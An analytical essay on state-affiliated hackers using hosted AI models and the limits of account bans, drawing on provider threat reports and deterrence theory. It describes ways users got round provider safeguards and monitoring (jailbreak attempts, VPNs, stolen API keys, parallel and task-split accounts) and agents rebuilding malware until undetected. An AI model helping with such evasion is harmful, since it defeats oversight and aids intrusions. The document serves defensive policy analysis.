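# State-affiliated hackers, commercial AI models and the limits of account bans

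## Who the hackers are and how a provider bans them

Since February 2024, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic have reported finding hackers who work for governments among the users of their AI models, and have closed the hackers' accounts. The models are large language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text. They can translate, answer questions and write or correct computer code, all of which is useful to someone breaking into a network. The hackers usually work from countries whose governments will not extradite them, so losing the account is often the only direct penalty they face.

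A ban at least interrupts whatever work was running through the account (disruption). It may also discourage the next attempt, either because the hacker fears consequences afterwards (deterrence by punishment) or because the attempt no longer looks likely to succeed or worth the effort (deterrence by denial). But the hacker may also move to another account, provider, model or method (displacement). How much a ban achieves depends largely on how easy that move is.

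### Officers, contractors and tolerated criminals

A state-affiliated hacker is a person or group that breaks into computer systems for a government, as its employee, contractor or tolerated ally. Some are soldiers. *APT28* (2017), an entry in a public catalogue of hacking groups that the American research organisation MITRE still updates, attributes a group active since at least 2004 to Unit 26165 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.

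Others work for private firms. According to the FBI's *Beijing Leveraging Freelance Hackers and Information Security Companies to Compromise Computer Networks* (2025), the Chinese company Anxun, or i-Soon, has worked with at least 43 bureaus of China's intelligence and police ministries. The Justice Department (2025) alleges that i-Soon charged those ministries between about $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. Sometimes a ministry ordered the break-in. In other cases i-Soon's staff stole data on their own initiative and then looked for a government buyer, which makes it hard to say whether they were working for the state at a given time. The department's indictments name two police officers, eight i-Soon employees and two freelancers.

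Tim Maurer's book *Cyber Mercenaries* sorts these ties by how tightly the government controls the hackers, according to a review by Weber (2018), *States and Their Proxies in Cyber Operations*. A state "delegates" when it has effective control over the hackers. It "orchestrates" when it gives money and logistical help to people who already share its aims, as Iran has done with students. It "sanctions" hackers, in the sense of tolerating them, when it ignores what they do. Maurer finds toleration most common in the countries of the former Soviet Union, where the authorities leave even private criminals alone as long as their targets are abroad. He says China began with toleration in the 1990s and has moved to delegation under Xi Jinping. Looser ties are easier to deny, and the FBI says deniability is one thing the Chinese government gets from its contractors and freelancers.

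Reports about these groups are confusing because one group can have a dozen names. According to CrowdStrike, a security company that tracks hackers, each firm sees a different part of the activity through its own telemetry (the technical data it collects) and applies its own standards in deciding what belongs together. MITRE lists fifteen names besides APT28 for the GRU group, including Fancy Bear, Sofacy, STRONTIUM and Forest Blizzard. Microsoft and CrowdStrike have matched up their names for more than 80 groups, but Microsoft's *Announcing a new strategic collaboration to bring clarity to threat actor naming* says they are not trying to create a single standard.

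In February 2024, OpenAI closed the accounts of five groups, including Charcoal Typhoon. The FBI lists Charcoal Typhoon as one of the names researchers use for i-Soon, a contractor. If OpenAI and the FBI use the name for the same people, the Charcoal Typhoon accounts belonged to i-Soon's staff.

### Models, accounts and keys

A provider is a company that runs an AI model on its own servers and sells or gives access to it. A hosted model is one that people can use only through those servers, so the provider can monitor its use and cut a user off. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both run on hosted models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers that training produced, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. A hacker who runs a copy on their own machine doesn't need an account, so the developer can't cut them off by closing one.

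People use a hosted model through an account, either by typing into a website or app or by writing software that calls the model directly. The software sends an API key, a secret string that grants access and identifies which account to bill. It can also give the model tools, such as a scanner or a command line, and let it plan and carry out many steps while a human directs or reviews. This is called agentic use, and it allows more of an intrusion to pass through a provider's servers.

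A provider can therefore see a user's requests, the model's answers, the times of day, the network address and the payment details. Together these can reveal a lot about the user's personal life. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group of Chinese-speaking operators who probably live in Changsha, two of them undergraduates in computing. One had been an intern at the Chinese security company Sangfor and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin.

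This view is incomplete, and a careful user can hide more from it. Russian users whom OpenAI banned in the summer of 2026 had hidden behind VPNs, services that pass traffic through a computer somewhere else (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*). They were spreading propaganda, but a VPN works the same way for hackers. A stolen API key can also hide who the user is, because, as Anthropic points out, activity on it appears to come from the key's legitimate owner. Anthropic describes criminals who used one such key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations.

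Also, not everything users type is true. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* describes another Russian propaganda campaign, whose operators used ChatGPT to write internal reports on their own successes. For some of these reports, they asked for help finding incidents they could take credit for without having been involved. OpenAI could read the reports but could not corroborate all the claims in them.

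### From a signal to a closed account

Enforcement starts with a signal, which may come from classifiers, automated programs that score conversations for signs of misuse, or from another company's tip. OpenAI's bans of February 2024 began with a tip from Microsoft, which was then tracking more than 300 hacking groups, 160 of them tied to states, and had records of the servers and digital identities they used. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) describes how its analysts collected data on activity from attacker infrastructure they already knew and passed it to OpenAI, which looked for abuse on its own platform. Such a tip is a strong lead because it links the activity to a known group before the provider finds a suspicious conversation. It works only on hackers who are already known and who reach the model from equipment that someone is watching.

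Investigators then look for other accounts that belong to the same people. Shared payment details, a common network address or the same unusual piece of code can link accounts. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), the company's intelligence, safety, security and integrity teams do this work, and they also use its own models to pursue leads and assess what the users are after. It helps to find the linked accounts before closing any of them, because closing one warns the person who holds the others.

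Attribution is a judgement, made with a stated level of confidence, about who is behind an operation. The evidence is usually circumstantial. Anthropic links one espionage operation to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian group that CrowdStrike tracks as Cozy Bear, because one operator spoke Russian, the methods and the targets in the Ukrainian and other European governments fitted the group, and the attribution was consistent with public reporting. The attribution does not name an officer or a unit. Attribution is also getting harder. Analysts used to take a sophisticated attack as a sign of a well-funded state service, but Anthropic's investigators now consider that sign unreliable because individuals working with AI have sustained campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

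A provider can ban an account without knowing who is behind it. Its rules can forbid hacking by any user, so it only needs to show what the account did. CNA reported that OpenAI did not identify the ultimate operators when it closed the accounts behind the Russian campaign and a separate Iranian one in October 2026. Leaving the operators unidentified hardly matters for stopping the use, but it matters more for deterrence, because a government is hard to hold accountable if nobody has named it.

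In an account ban, the provider closes the accounts it has tied to an actor, which ends access through those accounts only. OpenAI also lists milder measures, such as limiting what a user can access. Investigators then use what they have learned to write new detection rules, which are meant to flag the same prompts, tools or habits if they reappear under another name. After banning the Changsha group, Anthropic added monitoring meant to catch and ban related activity.

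The provider may also warn others. Microsoft promised in 2024 to notify other AI companies when it saw a known group using their services, and to share the data so they could verify the finding and act under their own policies. Anthropic says it contacted government authorities, industry partners and the victims about the criminals who had used the stolen key. Warning victims may do more immediate good than the ban, because they can then change passwords, cancel keys and shut the intruder out. The provider then describes some cases in a threat report, its published account of misuse it has found and acted on.

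Most of what outsiders know about this process comes from such reports, and the companies choose which cases to include. The companies do not claim to catch everyone. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it would "not be able to stop every instance" of misuse by these groups.

### What a ban leaves in place

After a ban, the person behind the account keeps their job, colleagues, skills and any data they have stolen. The operators whom Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority, and closing a Claude account does not recover them. Code that the model has already written keeps running. Other providers' models remain available unless those providers act too, and open-weight models remain available regardless.

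How much a ban disrupts hackers therefore depends on what they still need from the model. The groups banned in 2024 had mostly wanted translations, research and help with simple scripts. Once a model has corrected a script, the user no longer needs the model for that script. The operation linked to Midnight Blizzard was more vulnerable to a ban because it relied more heavily on AI. Its operators had set up AI agents to check whether security products detected their malware, and to modify and rebuild it until it went undetected. Without a model, this process stops, and the malware already in place becomes easier to catch as defenders learn to recognise it. But the operators can resume once they connect another model that is good enough.

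### When the police can follow

For an ordinary criminal, losing the account may be the least serious consequence. Seven people in South Korea allegedly used generative AI to hack some 90 organisations, stole 8.2 million records and sent threatening emails to 38 of the victims. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seven arrested for using generative AI to hack 90 organizations*, police began investigating in June after one victim complained, caught six suspects between July and September, and arrested the alleged ringleader on 15 October. Police also say they recovered all the stolen records containing personal information, which no provider could have done. BNT, Bulgaria's national television company, reports that officers in Sofia arrested a 19-year-old who had allegedly used AI in attacks on state institutions and broadcasters, including BNT itself. Officers seized his computers and phones,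 and prosecutors charged him with three offences.

The threat of arrest reinforces a ban on people like these. The provider's records can help the police identify them, and anyone who opens a new account under a false name risks arrest as well as another closure. When a government protects the hacker, the provider can pass on the same records, but no arrest follows.

The breach of Yahoo, which began in 2014 and had nothing to do with AI, shows the difference within a single conspiracy. American prosecutors charged four men: two officers of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, and two hackers, Alexsey Belan and Karim Baratov. The FSB men had "protected, directed, facilitated, and paid criminal hackers", American officials said, according to Fortune (2017). Belan already faced two sets of American charges for earlier break-ins, and the Russian government had not answered requests for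 his arrest. Baratov lived in Canada, where Toronto police arrested him a week after the authorities received a provisional warrant. When he pleaded guilty, his three co-defendants were still at large in Russia, according to the Justice Department's *Canadian Hacker Who Conspired and Aided Russian FSB Officers Pleads Guilty*. He received five years in prison and a fine that took all his remaining assets, according to the department's *International Hacker-For-Hire Who Conspired With and Aided Russian FSB Officers Sentenced*.

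Baratov also worked for a government but lived outside its borders, which suggests that the protection depends more on where a hacker lives and travels than on who pays him. It may also have conditions. The Changsha group gathered material that matched the interests of Chinese intelligence, but Anthropic found that its members concentrated their hands-on break-ins on victims inside China. If China tolerates hackers only as long as they attack foreigners, it might not protect this group.

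## What deterrence theory says about a ban

A hacker whose government shields him from arrest might still stop if he had something else to lose. The political scientist Joseph Nye, in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), defines deterrence as dissuading someone from an act by making them believe it will leave them worse off. Deterrence therefore depends on what hackers believe, and even excellent detection won't deter those who have never heard of it.

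Nye thinks the common comparison between deterring hacking and deterring nuclear attack is misleading, because nuclear deterrence aims to prevent every attack. Most hacking is more like crime, which governments find worth deterring even though they can't prevent all of it. Research on crime is therefore a sensible source of evidence on what makes a penalty work.

### When the penalty is a closed account

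Crime researchers distinguish the certainty of a penalty (how likely it is to follow the act) from its speed and severity. NSI's *Perceptual Deterrence* (2024) ranks certainty as the strongest influence on behaviour, speed next and severity last. Daniel Nagin, in *Deterrence*, concludes more narrowly that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the severity of what follows. One explanation is that an arrest has its own consequences, such as censure from friends and family, before any court passes sentence. He is less sure about the effect of speed, which is hard to measure, and notes that someone facing an unpleasant penalty may prefer to get it over with.

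This seems to favour bans, because a provider sees everything that passes through an account and can close it without waiting for a court. But Nagin adds that getting caught has to lead to something distasteful. He describes a randomised trial in which Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski compared ways of getting people to pay overdue court fines. The imminent threat of jail, even for a short time, was a powerful incentive, an effect the researchers called "the miracle of the cells". Although the threat was highly certain, people paid because they wanted to avoid jail.

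For a GRU officer, the only certain consequence is a closed account. His employer can get him another, and his colleagues presumably don't think less of him for breaking into foreign networks, since that is his job. Nagin treats the certainty of punishment as a chain of probabilities, such as the probability of being caught and then of being convicted once caught. As long as the officer stays in Russia, getting caught doesn't lead to conviction, so better detection makes him more likely to lose an account but no more likely to go to prison.

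A ban may hurt freelancers and contractors more, because they pay for their own accounts and lose money when work is late. But an account costs little compared with the $10,000 or more that i-Soon allegedly charged for a single inbox.

A provider can't easily make the penalty more severe, because it falls on an identity that the hacker can replace. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyses this problem for the internet in general. When people can easily get a new identity, they can misbehave without harming their reputation. Friedman and Resnick find that a good deal of cooperation can survive if newcomers must first accept poor treatment from people with established reputations.

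An AI provider could similarly restrict what new accounts can do until their users have proved who they are or built up a record of harmless use. Losing an old account would then be a setback, because its replacement would be restricted. But honest newcomers would face the same restrictions, and a hacker with a stolen API key would start with somebody else's good record.

Norms could also restrain the hacker's government. Nye counts this as deterrence, though some theorists would not. A government that breaks a shared rule loses standing abroad, provided others can tell who did it, and a threat report can supply that attribution. Nye thinks a taboo on attacking certain targets, such as civilian infrastructure in peacetime, is more achievable than one on tools, because the same program can serve legitimate and malicious ends. But ordinary espionage does not break such a taboo. The United States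 says it does not spy for commercial advantage, but it makes no such claim about political and military spying. A report that Russian hackers read a foreign ministry's email is therefore unlikely to damage Russia's standing much.

Nye's other mechanism is entanglement, where an attack would damage the attacker's own interests because its economy and the target's depend on each other. He expects it to restrain China more than North Korea, which trades little. Closing a handful of accounts hardly changes how much either government would lose from an attack.

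### Denial and disruption

Deterrence by denial doesn't require anyone to know who the hacker is. According to Nye, it works by using up attackers' time and resources until the attack stops looking worthwhile. One of the methods he borrows from crime prevention, controlling tools, is close to what a provider does when it closes an account. However, he expects denial to work mainly on criminals and weaker states, because a major intelligence service that puts in the time and effort will get through most defences.

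A ban is also an indirect form of denial, because it blocks access to the tool without securing the target. The hacker can attack the same network with another model, or by hand. How much this displacement undermines the ban depends on how much worse the alternative is. If he switches to a weaker model and takes twice as long, the ban has hindered him even though he never considered giving up.

A ban can disrupt a hacker's work regardless of what he thinks. The rough equivalent in criminology is incapacitation, which Nagin defines as the crimes averted because offenders are physically isolated in prison. He criticises studies of imprisonment that failed to separate this from deterrence, and the same mistake is easy to make with bans. If a group's activity drops in the week after a ban, its members may just be waiting for new accounts. Unlike prison, a ban leaves the hacker free, so the disruption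 can end as soon as he regains access.

### The case against relying on deterrence

*Deterrence is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017), by Michael Fischerkeller of the Institute for Defense Analyses and the political scientist Richard Harknett, argues that deterrence is the wrong strategy against most hacking by states. Deterrence is meant to prevent contact between adversaries by threatening force, as Fischerkeller summarises it in *Toward a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017). But computer networks are so interconnected that contact never stops, and skilled attackers can hide their identities, so it is often unclear whom to punish.

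A penalty deters only if it outweighs what the attacker expects to gain. In *Initiative Persistence as the Central Approach for U.S. Cyber Strategy*, Fischerkeller and Harknett (2021) argue that mounting penalties never catch up with those gains, because attackers absorb some penalties, find ways around others and keep gaining from new operations. Fischerkeller and Harknett do think deterrence works against cyberattacks as destructive as an armed attack, because no state has yet carried one out against the United States. Espionage, which Nye says accounts for most serious intrusions, falls below that level.

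Their alternative is persistent engagement, which US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, adopted in 2018. Its operators work against adversaries continuously instead of waiting to retaliate after an attack. They exploit weaknesses in adversaries' systems and look for weaknesses in their own side's systems before others exploit them.

This changes the purpose of imposing costs, as *Persistent Engagement and Cost Imposition* (Fischerkeller and Harknett, 2020) explains with an example. Cyber Command uploads malware it has found to VirusTotal, a website where security companies can study it. The companies improve their defences, and the attacker bears the cost of building a new version. Security improves because of the better defences, whether or not he changes his mind about attacking. Fischerkeller and Harknett would judge success by whether an attacker's presence in critical systems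 is "fleeting or enduring", not by whether he has given up.

A provider that keeps banning accounts, writing new detection rules and warning other companies is doing something similar, but it acts on its own servers and doesn't break into the hackers' machines. When the hacker is a protected officer with a salary, this is a more realistic account of what a ban can do than deterrence by punishment.

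Persistent engagement makes failure hard to recognise. *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium* (Healey and Snyder, 2026) finds no obvious reduction in hostile activity after eight years of the doctrine. It notes that Cyber Command reports dozens of activities to Congress but no case of an adversary backing down. The operations may still have been useful, since things might have been worse without them. The paper's main worry, that offensive operations provoke retaliation, hardly applies to closing an account, but its demand for success criteria and deadlines does. A provider that counts closed accounts will always have something to report, and the count rises when banned hackers open new accounts and are banned again.

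### An illustrative calculation

A better measure would be the share of time a hacker has access. Suppose an account lasts T days on average before the provider bans it, and the hacker needs d days to get another. Over many rounds, he has access for T/(T + d) of the time. The figures below are illustrative and assume that he uses one account at a time and always replaces a banned account.

| Days before a ban (T) | Days to re-enter (d) | Time with access | Bans per year |
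|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 91% | 33 |
| 5 | 1 | 83% | 61 |
| 10 | 2 | 83% | 30 |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 183 |
| 1 | 10 | 9% | 33 |

If an account lasts ten days and re-entry takes one, the hacker has access 91% of the time despite 33 bans a year. Detecting the account within one day reduces this to 50%. To reduce it much further, the provider also has to slow re-entry. If each account lasts one day and re-entry takes ten, the hacker has access only 9% of the time, with the same number of bans.

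The share depends only on the ratio of T to d, so detecting the hacker twice as fast reduces his access as much as making re-entry take twice as long. Either change lowers the share from 91% to 83%. But faster detection also makes him replace accounts about twice as often, which matters if each replacement takes money or effort.

The cost of re-entry doesn't appear in the formula, because a hacker who pays more and returns just as quickly has the same access as before. He does pay more for each day of it, however. If a new account costs $100 in fees, false documents and staff time, a day of access costs $10 when accounts last ten days and $100 when they last one. If a day with the model is worth $500 to him, he will keep coming back until an account that lasts ten days costs more than $5,000 to replace, or one that lasts a day costs more than $500. Beyond that point he has a reason not to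 return, and disruption becomes deterrence by denial. An intelligence service may value a day of access far more than a freelancer does, so the same measures could deter the freelancer but only inconvenience the service.

A hacker can also keep a second account. If the provider finds the two accounts independently, he loses access only while both are banned. If each account lasts ten days before a ban and takes one day to replace, he has access more than 99% of the time. If each lasts one day and takes one day to replace, he has access 75% of the time, compared with 50% for a single account. The second account doesn't help if the provider links the two and closes them together.

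The formula also counts every day of access as equally useful, so it leaves out the work lost when an account is banned. Suppose the hacker needs half a day to rebuild his set-up on each new account. If accounts last ten days, he does useful work 86% of the time. If they last one day, he has access 50% of the time but does useful work only 25% of the time. A long agentic operation might never finish under those conditions, while someone who only wants a document translated would barely notice the interruption.

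A ban can also have lasting effects. If the provider learns how the hacker works and shares this, others can block his methods even after he gets a new account. Nye notes that a victim who publishes an attacker's code, so that others can patch against it, sets the attacker back without knowing who he is. The setback is especially large if the code exploited a flaw that nobody else knew about. A new account also will not get the hacker back into the network of a victim who has acted on a warning. A ban that reduces access by only nine percentage points may therefore still end a particular operation.

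In another respect, the formula overstates how effective bans are, because it measures access to only one provider. The hacker may use another provider's model while locked out.

### If bans are only meant to disrupt

A provider could reply that it never expected bans to deter anyone, that it closes accounts to stop the harm done through them, and that a hacker's return doesn't undo what the ban prevented in the meantime. OpenAI admitted in 2024 that it could not stop every instance of misuse, which fits this more modest aim. The theory of persistent engagement fits it too. *Letter to the Editor* (Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett, 2023) accepts that continuous operations might eventually have a "deterrent effect", but doesn't regard that as evidence of a deterrence strategy.

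Others see deterrence as part of the purpose of persistent engagement. According to The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace*, the approach is meant to disrupt attacks and reinforce deterrence by raising adversaries' costs. Lawfare's *Cost Imposition Is the Point* attributes a similar view to the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which proposed a new American cyber strategy in 2020. The commission saw imposing costs as a way to convince opponents that the costs of their operations outweigh the benefits.

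With bans, disruption and deterrence are harder to separate than this dispute suggests. In the calculation above, the same ban disrupts a hacker who can replace his account for $100 and deters one who would have to spend $5,000, whatever the provider intended. The modest defence is fair for a salaried hacker with state backing, but it commits the provider to banning him every time he returns and to showing that each interruption lasts long enough to matter.

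### Whether to ban or keep watching

A more serious objection is that a ban cuts off a source of intelligence. While the account stays open, the provider can see the hacker's targets, tools and working hours. Once he loses the account, he knows that someone has noticed him. He may drop the habits that gave him away, or move to an open-weight model where no provider can see what he does.

Governments face the same choice. Before the 2018 American elections, Cyber Command reportedly got into the systems of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran online influence campaigns. Fischerkeller and Harknett write that it could have stayed hidden to learn about the agency's plans, and perhaps did for a while, but it then made its presence known. They think the Russians then probably rushed to check their security and work out what the Americans had seen, which distracted them from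 the elections.

Publishing the evidence can do even more harm than revealing that one has it. When the United States blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, it first tried not to explain fully how it knew, and many technical experts were sceptical. According to Nye, their scepticism eased after a press leak suggested that the Americans had access to North Korean networks, but the leak also exposed a sensitive source. A provider that describes its detection methods in a threat report runs a similar risk.

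The argument for banning a hacker immediately is that people get hurt while the provider watches him. The longer a ban would keep him out, the more additional harm watching allows. If he would return one day after a ban and keep his new account, watching him for ten days gives him one extra day of access. If he would need ten days to return, it gives him ten extra days.

Watching a hacker instead of banning them can do harm even when re-entry is easy, because one extra day can be enough to steal a database, and an operation interrupted by a ban may not recover. The provider must also decide whether to warn the victims. If it does, they will change their passwords and the hacker may realise that someone is watching. If it doesn't, it is knowingly letting its model be used in the break-in. Watching also helps only if somebody acts on what the provider learns.

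How long a provider should watch a hacker before banning him probably depends on what he is doing. Watching someone translate technical articles for a few more weeks carries little risk and may reveal who he works for. If he is using a model as an agent to break into networks, the provider has much less time. It might reasonably wait long enough to find the linked accounts and identify the victims, then close all the accounts at once and send the warnings. After that, each day of watching is likely to teach it less than the day before, while the hacker can still do as much damage.

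## The first bans and the reports of 2024 and 2025

On 14 February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had found five state-affiliated groups using OpenAI's models and had closed their accounts. Over the next twenty months, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic published further cases. In most of them, hackers asked the model questions and did the hacking elsewhere. Hackers have since handed models much more of the work, so these cases no longer reflect current practice, but they still show what happened when a provider cut off people who could manage without its models.

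### The five groups of February 2024

The table combines OpenAI's list of what each group did with Microsoft's more detailed one. Phishing emails trick the recipient into opening a malicious file or giving up a password.

| Group | Government | What it used the models for |
|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard | Russia (GRU) | Research on satellite communications and radar imaging; basic scripts |
| Emerald Sleet | North Korea | Finding defence experts and think tanks; understanding known software flaws; drafting phishing emails |
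| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran (Revolutionary Guards) | Drafting phishing emails; web and app code; ways to evade antivirus software |
| Charcoal Typhoon | China | Research on companies and security tools; correcting code; drafting phishing emails |
| Salmon Typhoon | China | Translating technical papers; looking up intelligence agencies; correcting code; ways to hide a running program |

Much of this helped the groups with work they were already doing. Emerald Sleet had spent 2023 posing as universities and charities to get experts on North Korea to share their views, and the model helped it find more experts and write to them. One Crimson Sandstorm email was made to look as if it came from an international development agency, and another was meant to lure prominent feminists to a website the hackers had built. Forest Blizzard's questions about satellites and radar may have had more to do with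 the war in Ukraine than with hacking.

Salmon Typhoon was the only group for which Microsoft indicated a period of use, all of 2023. Microsoft thought the group was still working out whether a model was a good source of information, and compared many of the group's questions to web searches. When the group asked for code that looked malicious, the model declined to write it.

The two companies found no significant attacks that used the models they monitored, and no especially new techniques. OpenAI said this was consistent with earlier tests with outside experts, in which GPT-4, its best model at the time, gave attackers only "limited, incremental" help beyond what they could get from public tools without AI. The tests are stronger evidence of what the model could do, because the cases show only what these groups asked for. A request to translate a paper, for example, would get much the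 same result from a far more dangerous model.

Microsoft also published four principles for responding to such users. It promises to disrupt any malicious group it catches using its AI services, notify other providers, exchange information regularly with others in the field, and report publicly on what it found and did. The principles cover state hackers, criminal syndicates and groups that run influence campaigns.

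Under the first principle, Microsoft acts because of who the user is, so it can cut off a GRU officer even if he only wants help with a script. This approach made sense when most requests were harmless in themselves. But it depends on attribution, so a hacker who returns under an unfamiliar identity can ask the same questions until someone recognises him again.

### Tips from outside

OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024), published that October, described three more state-linked groups. OpenAI found all three after tips from outside the company.

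SweetSpecter, a suspected Chinese group, exposed its ChatGPT accounts by attacking OpenAI. In May 2024 a source warned the company that the group was emailing its employees. The sender posed as a ChatGPT user who needed support, and the attachment would have installed malware that could take screenshots and copy files. OpenAI's security controls blocked the emails before they reached corporate inboxes. Its investigators traced the infrastructure behind the emails and found ChatGPT accounts that also used it. The users had asked how to find servers with Log4Shell (a well-known flaw in widely used software), how to exploit a car manufacturer's systems, and which attachment names would get past filters.

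CyberAv3ngers, a group that public reports tie to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, attacks the small industrial computers that control pumps and machinery. It had broken into equipment at a water authority in Pennsylvania in November 2023, and a month later an attack cut off water to part of County Mayo, Ireland, for two days. The group asked ChatGPT for the default passwords of industrial devices and a list of routers commonly used in Jordanian industry. OpenAI noted that an attacker would once have looked up much of this with a search engine.

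The third group, STORM-0817, was building Android spyware that could copy contacts, call logs, files and the phone's location. It also wanted a program to collect details of people's Instagram followers, and apparently tested it on an Iranian journalist who had criticised the government. The group probably gave away more than it gained, because the spyware was unfinished and the hackers pasted in their code for correction, which let OpenAI learn what the spyware would collect and which server it reported to during testing.

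OpenAI closed the accounts in all three cases and judged that its models had given the groups nothing they could not have got from public sources. It did not say how long the groups had used ChatGPT or what they did after the bans. It shared technical details of the STORM-0817 case with other companies, which could help them block the spyware's server.

The bans of February 2024 also began with a tip, as did a set of bans on accounts linked to North Korea a year later. Tips help because a hacker's request can look like ordinary work. For example, an engineer who has inherited an old router might also ask for its default password. OpenAI has said that many such requests fall into a "gray zone", and that it therefore looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging single exchanges.

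In June 2025, infrastructure again linked accounts to state-affiliated hackers. OpenAI's *Vixen and Keyhole Panda* (2025) describes bans on accounts that used infrastructure related to two Chinese groups, Vixen Panda (APT15) and Keyhole Panda (APT5). The users wanted help with vulnerability research, scripts, translation and technical problems in their operations. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Report Identifies Malicious Use of AI in Cloud-Based Cyber Threats* (2025) adds that they used ChatGPT for stealing login details and mapping networks.

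### Google's study of Gemini

In January 2025 the Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025) published *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, a study of how government-backed groups it tracked had used the web version of Gemini, Google's chatbot. TechTarget reported that the research took place during 2024 and identified groups from more than 20 countries. The groups mainly used Gemini to research targets and software flaws and to produce text, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google report finds state-based hackers are using AI for research* (2025). Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Nation State Backed Groups Using AI for Malicious Purposes* (2025) also mentions coding and attempts at jailbreaking, or wording a request so that the model ignores its safeguards.

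Google found that none of this had led the groups to new techniques. Sandra Joyce, vice-president of Google Threat Intelligence, later summed it up as "mostly productivity gains". Google's finding made OpenAI's similar judgement more credible, because Google's own analysts had studied a different model and different users.

The study also showed that a ban by one company could do little to cut off hackers' access to AI, because those working for China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were using both ChatGPT and Gemini in 2024.

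### The North Korean job applicants

North Korea earns money by placing workers in remote jobs at Western companies under false names. These workers mostly do ordinary programming, so they are not hackers in the usual sense, but their employers give them access to internal systems. American prosecutors have charged people over such schemes.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025) reported that the company had banned dozens of accounts that fitted this pattern. The users had ChatGPT write résumés, invent referees and answer interview questions. Once they appeared to have jobs, they used it to write code and to make up excuses for avoiding video calls. OpenAI could not determine the users' locations or nationalities.

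Four months later, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported more bans for the same kind of fraud. Some users were now trying to generate résumés automatically, and some seemed to be hiring contractors, possibly in Africa, to apply for jobs. OpenAI did not say whether any of these users had also been banned in February, but either way, the earlier bans had not kept the scheme off ChatGPT.

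Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published in August, suggests that these workers relied on AI far more than the hackers did. Anthropic found that they seemed unable to write basic code or communicate professionally in English without Claude. About 80% of their use was consistent with already having a job. The largest share, 61%, was for building the parts of websites and apps that users see, and 10% was for preparing for interviews. North Korea used to train such workers for years at elite universities, which limited how many it could send out, but Anthropic thinks AI has removed that limit.

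If Anthropic is right, a ban should hurt these workers more than it hurt Forest Blizzard. Someone who can't do his job without a model may miss a deadline and be found out. But he can switch to any other good model, because he needs only ordinary programming help, which no provider has reason to refuse. Anthropic found the accounts through public reporting and tips from partners, closed them, and improved its tools for matching such information against activity on Claude.

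### Nine months in Vietnam

Anthropic's August report also describes the most serious state-linked case of the period. One or more Chinese-speaking hackers used Claude over nine months to attack critical infrastructure in Vietnam. The work included writing tools to scan Vietnamese internet addresses, cracking passwords, gaining fuller control of Linux machines and planning how to move through networks. Anthropic concluded that the hackers appeared to have compromised major telecommunications companies, government databases and systems for managing agriculture. Their methods, language and targets fitted a Chinese intelligence operation.

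OpenAI and Microsoft had seen nothing like this in February 2024, but it is less clear how much of it was due to Claude. Anthropic says the hackers used the model for 12 of the 14 tactics in MITRE's catalogue of attack methods. That shows wide use, but one question about a tactic could be enough for it to count. The hackers also knew Windows, Linux, web applications and databases well, and Anthropic did not estimate how far they would have got without Claude.

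Anthropic's analysts found the case by searching for suspicious activity, without an automatic alert. The company lists extra monitoring and sharing intelligence with the authorities as its response. It does not mention closing the accounts, although it does mention closing those of the North Korean workers. It may have closed the accounts in this case without saying so, or kept them open to watch.

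If the hackers kept the same accounts for all nine months and needed ten days to replace them after a ban, they would have had access about 96% of the time. Making it harder for banned users to return achieves little while detection is that slow.

Anthropic was much faster with the group behind Contagious Interview, a North Korean campaign that sends software developers fake job offers with malware hidden in a coding test. On 22 October 2024 the group opened four Claude accounts, using network addresses and domains that security researchers had already linked to North Korea. Anthropic's automatic checks banned two of them immediately. The hackers abandoned the other two without entering any prompts.

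This is the closest thing to deterrence in the reports of these years, because the hackers stopped using two accounts that still worked. They may have decided that Claude wasn't worth the trouble, or opened other accounts that Anthropic didn't recognise. Either way, the campaign continued, producing new malware and, according to outside researchers, compromising more than 140 victims. Anthropic claims only that it may have kept the hackers from using Claude to improve the campaign.

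### What they did after a ban

Emerald Sleet, one of the five groups banned in February 2024, seems to have been back on ChatGPT within a year. OpenAI's February 2025 report describes a set of accounts potentially tied to North Korean hackers, some of which behaved like Emerald Sleet. The users wanted a program to guess the passwords of computers that allow remote access, and phishing messages aimed at cryptocurrency investors. OpenAI judged that its models had either refused or offered nothing new, and banned the accounts.

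The attribution is tentative, and a group has many members, so these users may have been colleagues of the people banned in 2024. They may even have used ChatGPT all along, on accounts that OpenAI had missed. The difference matters little to the group, which had access to ChatGPT after the bans in either case.

But its presence helped defenders. While asking for help with code, one of the users revealed web addresses hosting malware that security companies apparently didn't know about. OpenAI submitted the addresses to an online scanning service, and several companies' products now detect the malware.

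Some hackers spread their work over many accounts. OpenAI's October report, also titled *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), describes a cluster whose users wrote in Korean and kept each account to one kind of task. One account might convert browser extensions from Chrome to Safari, while another configured VPN servers. Many of the accounts were active in the same narrow periods of the day. The activity overlapped with a campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions that the security company Trellix had linked to North Korea, but OpenAI could not independently confirm that link. OpenAI blocks access from North Korea, so if the link is right, these users had already got around that block.

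The users may have been a team in which everyone had their own account, or a few people who deliberately used separate accounts for separate tasks. Either way, losing one account would have interrupted only one task, but OpenAI had found that the accounts were connected and disabled them all.

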